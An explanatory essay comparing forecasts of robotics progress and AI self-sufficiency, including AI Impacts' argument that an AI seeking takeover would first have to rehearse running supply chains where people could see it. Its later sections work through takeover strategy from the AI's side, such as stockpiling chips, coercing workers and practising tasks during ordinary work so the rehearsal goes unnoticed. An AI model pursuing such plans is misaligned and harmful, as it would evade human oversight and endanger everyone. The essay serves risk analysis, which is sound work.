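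Agility's prices for its Digit humanoid show why the last 1% of a job might not be worth automating. Buying and maintaining a Digit costs about $76,000 a year over five years. If a worker costs $40 an hour, the robot has to replace 1,900 hours of labor a year to pay for itself. When other machines do 99% of a job that takes 2,000 hours a year, only 20 hours are left, so one Digit would have to cover the remainder of 95 such jobs. A large factory might have that many close together, but a remote substation wouldn't.

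But if output quickly grew 100-fold, the remaining 1% would take as many workers as the whole job did at the start, and companies might be unable to find them. Cotra expects AI companies to want such growth. If she is right, the shortage of workers would give companies a reason to automate even the odd jobs. In a slow-growing industry, people might keep doing these jobs for decades.

### Other forecasts

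Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of milestone. In another post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra notes that changing the definition of powerful AI can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects it within a few years. Forecasts about robots also cover very different achievements, from a single task to a whole economy.

In *Android Dreams*, a scenario about the future of robotics, robots do narrow tasks until 2030. By then, one fictional company has put 100,000 of them to work. Fitting robots into real workplaces takes as long in the scenario as solving the AI problem. Costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $21,000 after seven doublings.

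Rodney Brooks is more skeptical. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that walking humanoids will remain too unsafe to work close to people through January 1, 2036, unless somebody develops new kinds of mechanical systems. This would slow their sales, but the danger wouldn't matter to an AI with no people around. Brooks also argues that making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, which matters more here.

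Some robot makers are cautious too. Marc Theermann, chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, doubted that humanoids would be in homes in the foreseeable future, according to Longreads (2025). His doubt is weak evidence about industrial work, because homes are more varied than fabs and contain children and pets.

The table sorts the main dated forecasts by what they concern. Only the last two are about full independence.

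| Forecaster | Forecast | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 | AI that can do all white-collar work |
| IDC | About 510,000 humanoids shipped in 2030 | Mass production |
| *Android Dreams* | 100,000 robots at one company by 2030 | Mass use for narrow tasks |
| Chip industry survey | Late 2033, on average | Automated preventive maintenance in fabs |
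| Brooks | Not before 2036 without new mechanical systems | Walking humanoids that are safe near people |
| Cotra | More likely than not by 2036 | Self-sufficient AI |
| Lee | Less than 10% within 20 years, with a median of 50 years | Self-sufficient AI |

An AI takeover could happen before any of these robots arrive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon is compatible even with Lee's forecast, since an AI could seize power while people still ran the mines and power plants.

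### How much could AI speed up robotics?

If AI did research much faster than people do, better robots could arrive sooner. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, a system from Nvidia researchers that runs automated cycles of experiments with real robots, like those AI agents already run on computers. Clark calls it a crude form of self-improvement.

The benefit depends on how much of the work AI can speed up. If a project would normally take T years, and AI does a share p of it k times faster, then:

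new time = T × (1 − p + p ÷ k)

Suppose a better robot would take ten years to develop, and 60% of that time goes to design, programming and analysis. If AI does that work ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 years. Even if that work took no time, the project would still take four years.

Much of that remaining time goes to building and testing. Engineers can find random faults quickly by testing a hundred robots at once, but wear takes time to appear. To find out whether a gear lasts three years, they can run it for three years or overload it. The life of some gears falls with the cube of the load, so doubling the load would shorten the test to about four and a half months. But an overloaded gear may fail differently from one in normal use.

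AI could replace some physical tests with simulations and design the next version while the current one is still running, but factories would still take time to build. Even Tesla's Shanghai plant, which was built unusually fast, took most of a year. With very capable AI, Lee's forecast of fifty years therefore looks too long, though ten years is still not certain.

### Would an AI have to rehearse?

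AI Impacts argues that an AI planning to kill everyone would first have to show that it could live without them. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them.
2. It can't survive for long unless somebody runs the power grid, the fabs and their suppliers.
3. It can't be confident of running them itself until it has done so, because a skill it has never tried may fail.
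4. People would notice an AI making its own chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice that it was lying about its goals.

An AI would therefore have to risk its own survival or practice where people could see it. AI Impacts adds that people might be tempted to ask an AI to prove it could reproduce itself, and calls this request obviously dangerous.

One objection is that the AI could force or persuade workers to keep the supply chain going while it learned. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need the cooperation of experts all over the world, which is harder than winning over a small group. Another objection is that the AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts this possibility but argues that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize control.

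A reader objected that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's point of view, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations." The reader didn't list any, but stockpiling chips could be one. An AI with several years of spare chips wouldn't need every process to work the first time. Suppose it had to restart 100 processes, and each attempt took six months and had a 50% chance of success. Five years of spares would give it time for ten attempts at each process, which would raise its chance of restarting all of them from practically zero with one attempt each to about 91%, or (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰⁰.

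That calculation assumes that the AI has enough robots to work on everything at once, that failed attempts don't destroy equipment it can't replace, and that its robots can eventually carry out every process. More time wouldn't help with a process they could never do. Still, the calculation shows that an AI with large reserves could accept a lot of uncertainty about individual skills.

Ordinary automation weakens the fourth step, because an AI could get much of its practice while doing what companies had asked it to do. But Lee's last 1% strengthens that step. If people kept doing the odd jobs, the AI would never have run the whole supply chain without them, and removing them all for a test would be easy to notice. The AI could still record each time a person had to help, and practice those tasks separately.

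### What would change their minds

Cotra would like to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which tends to fall with experience. If general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer.

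Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and especially their cost and how easy they are to repair. Lee would take a rapid rise in numbers as a sign of having been too pessimistic, even if the robots weren't very good. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, but few of those robots went to factories or warehouses, and there is still little public evidence about repairs.

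Cotra and Lee disagree about what to conclude if specialized robots advance quickly but humanoids remain rare. Cotra would count any robot that took over a task from people as progress, and wants someone to track how many workers AI still needs. Lee would take the shortage of humanoids as a sign that people still had an essential role. If companies could instead put humanoids directly into a growing share of jobs, Lee could imagine that share reaching 100% after a decade or so.
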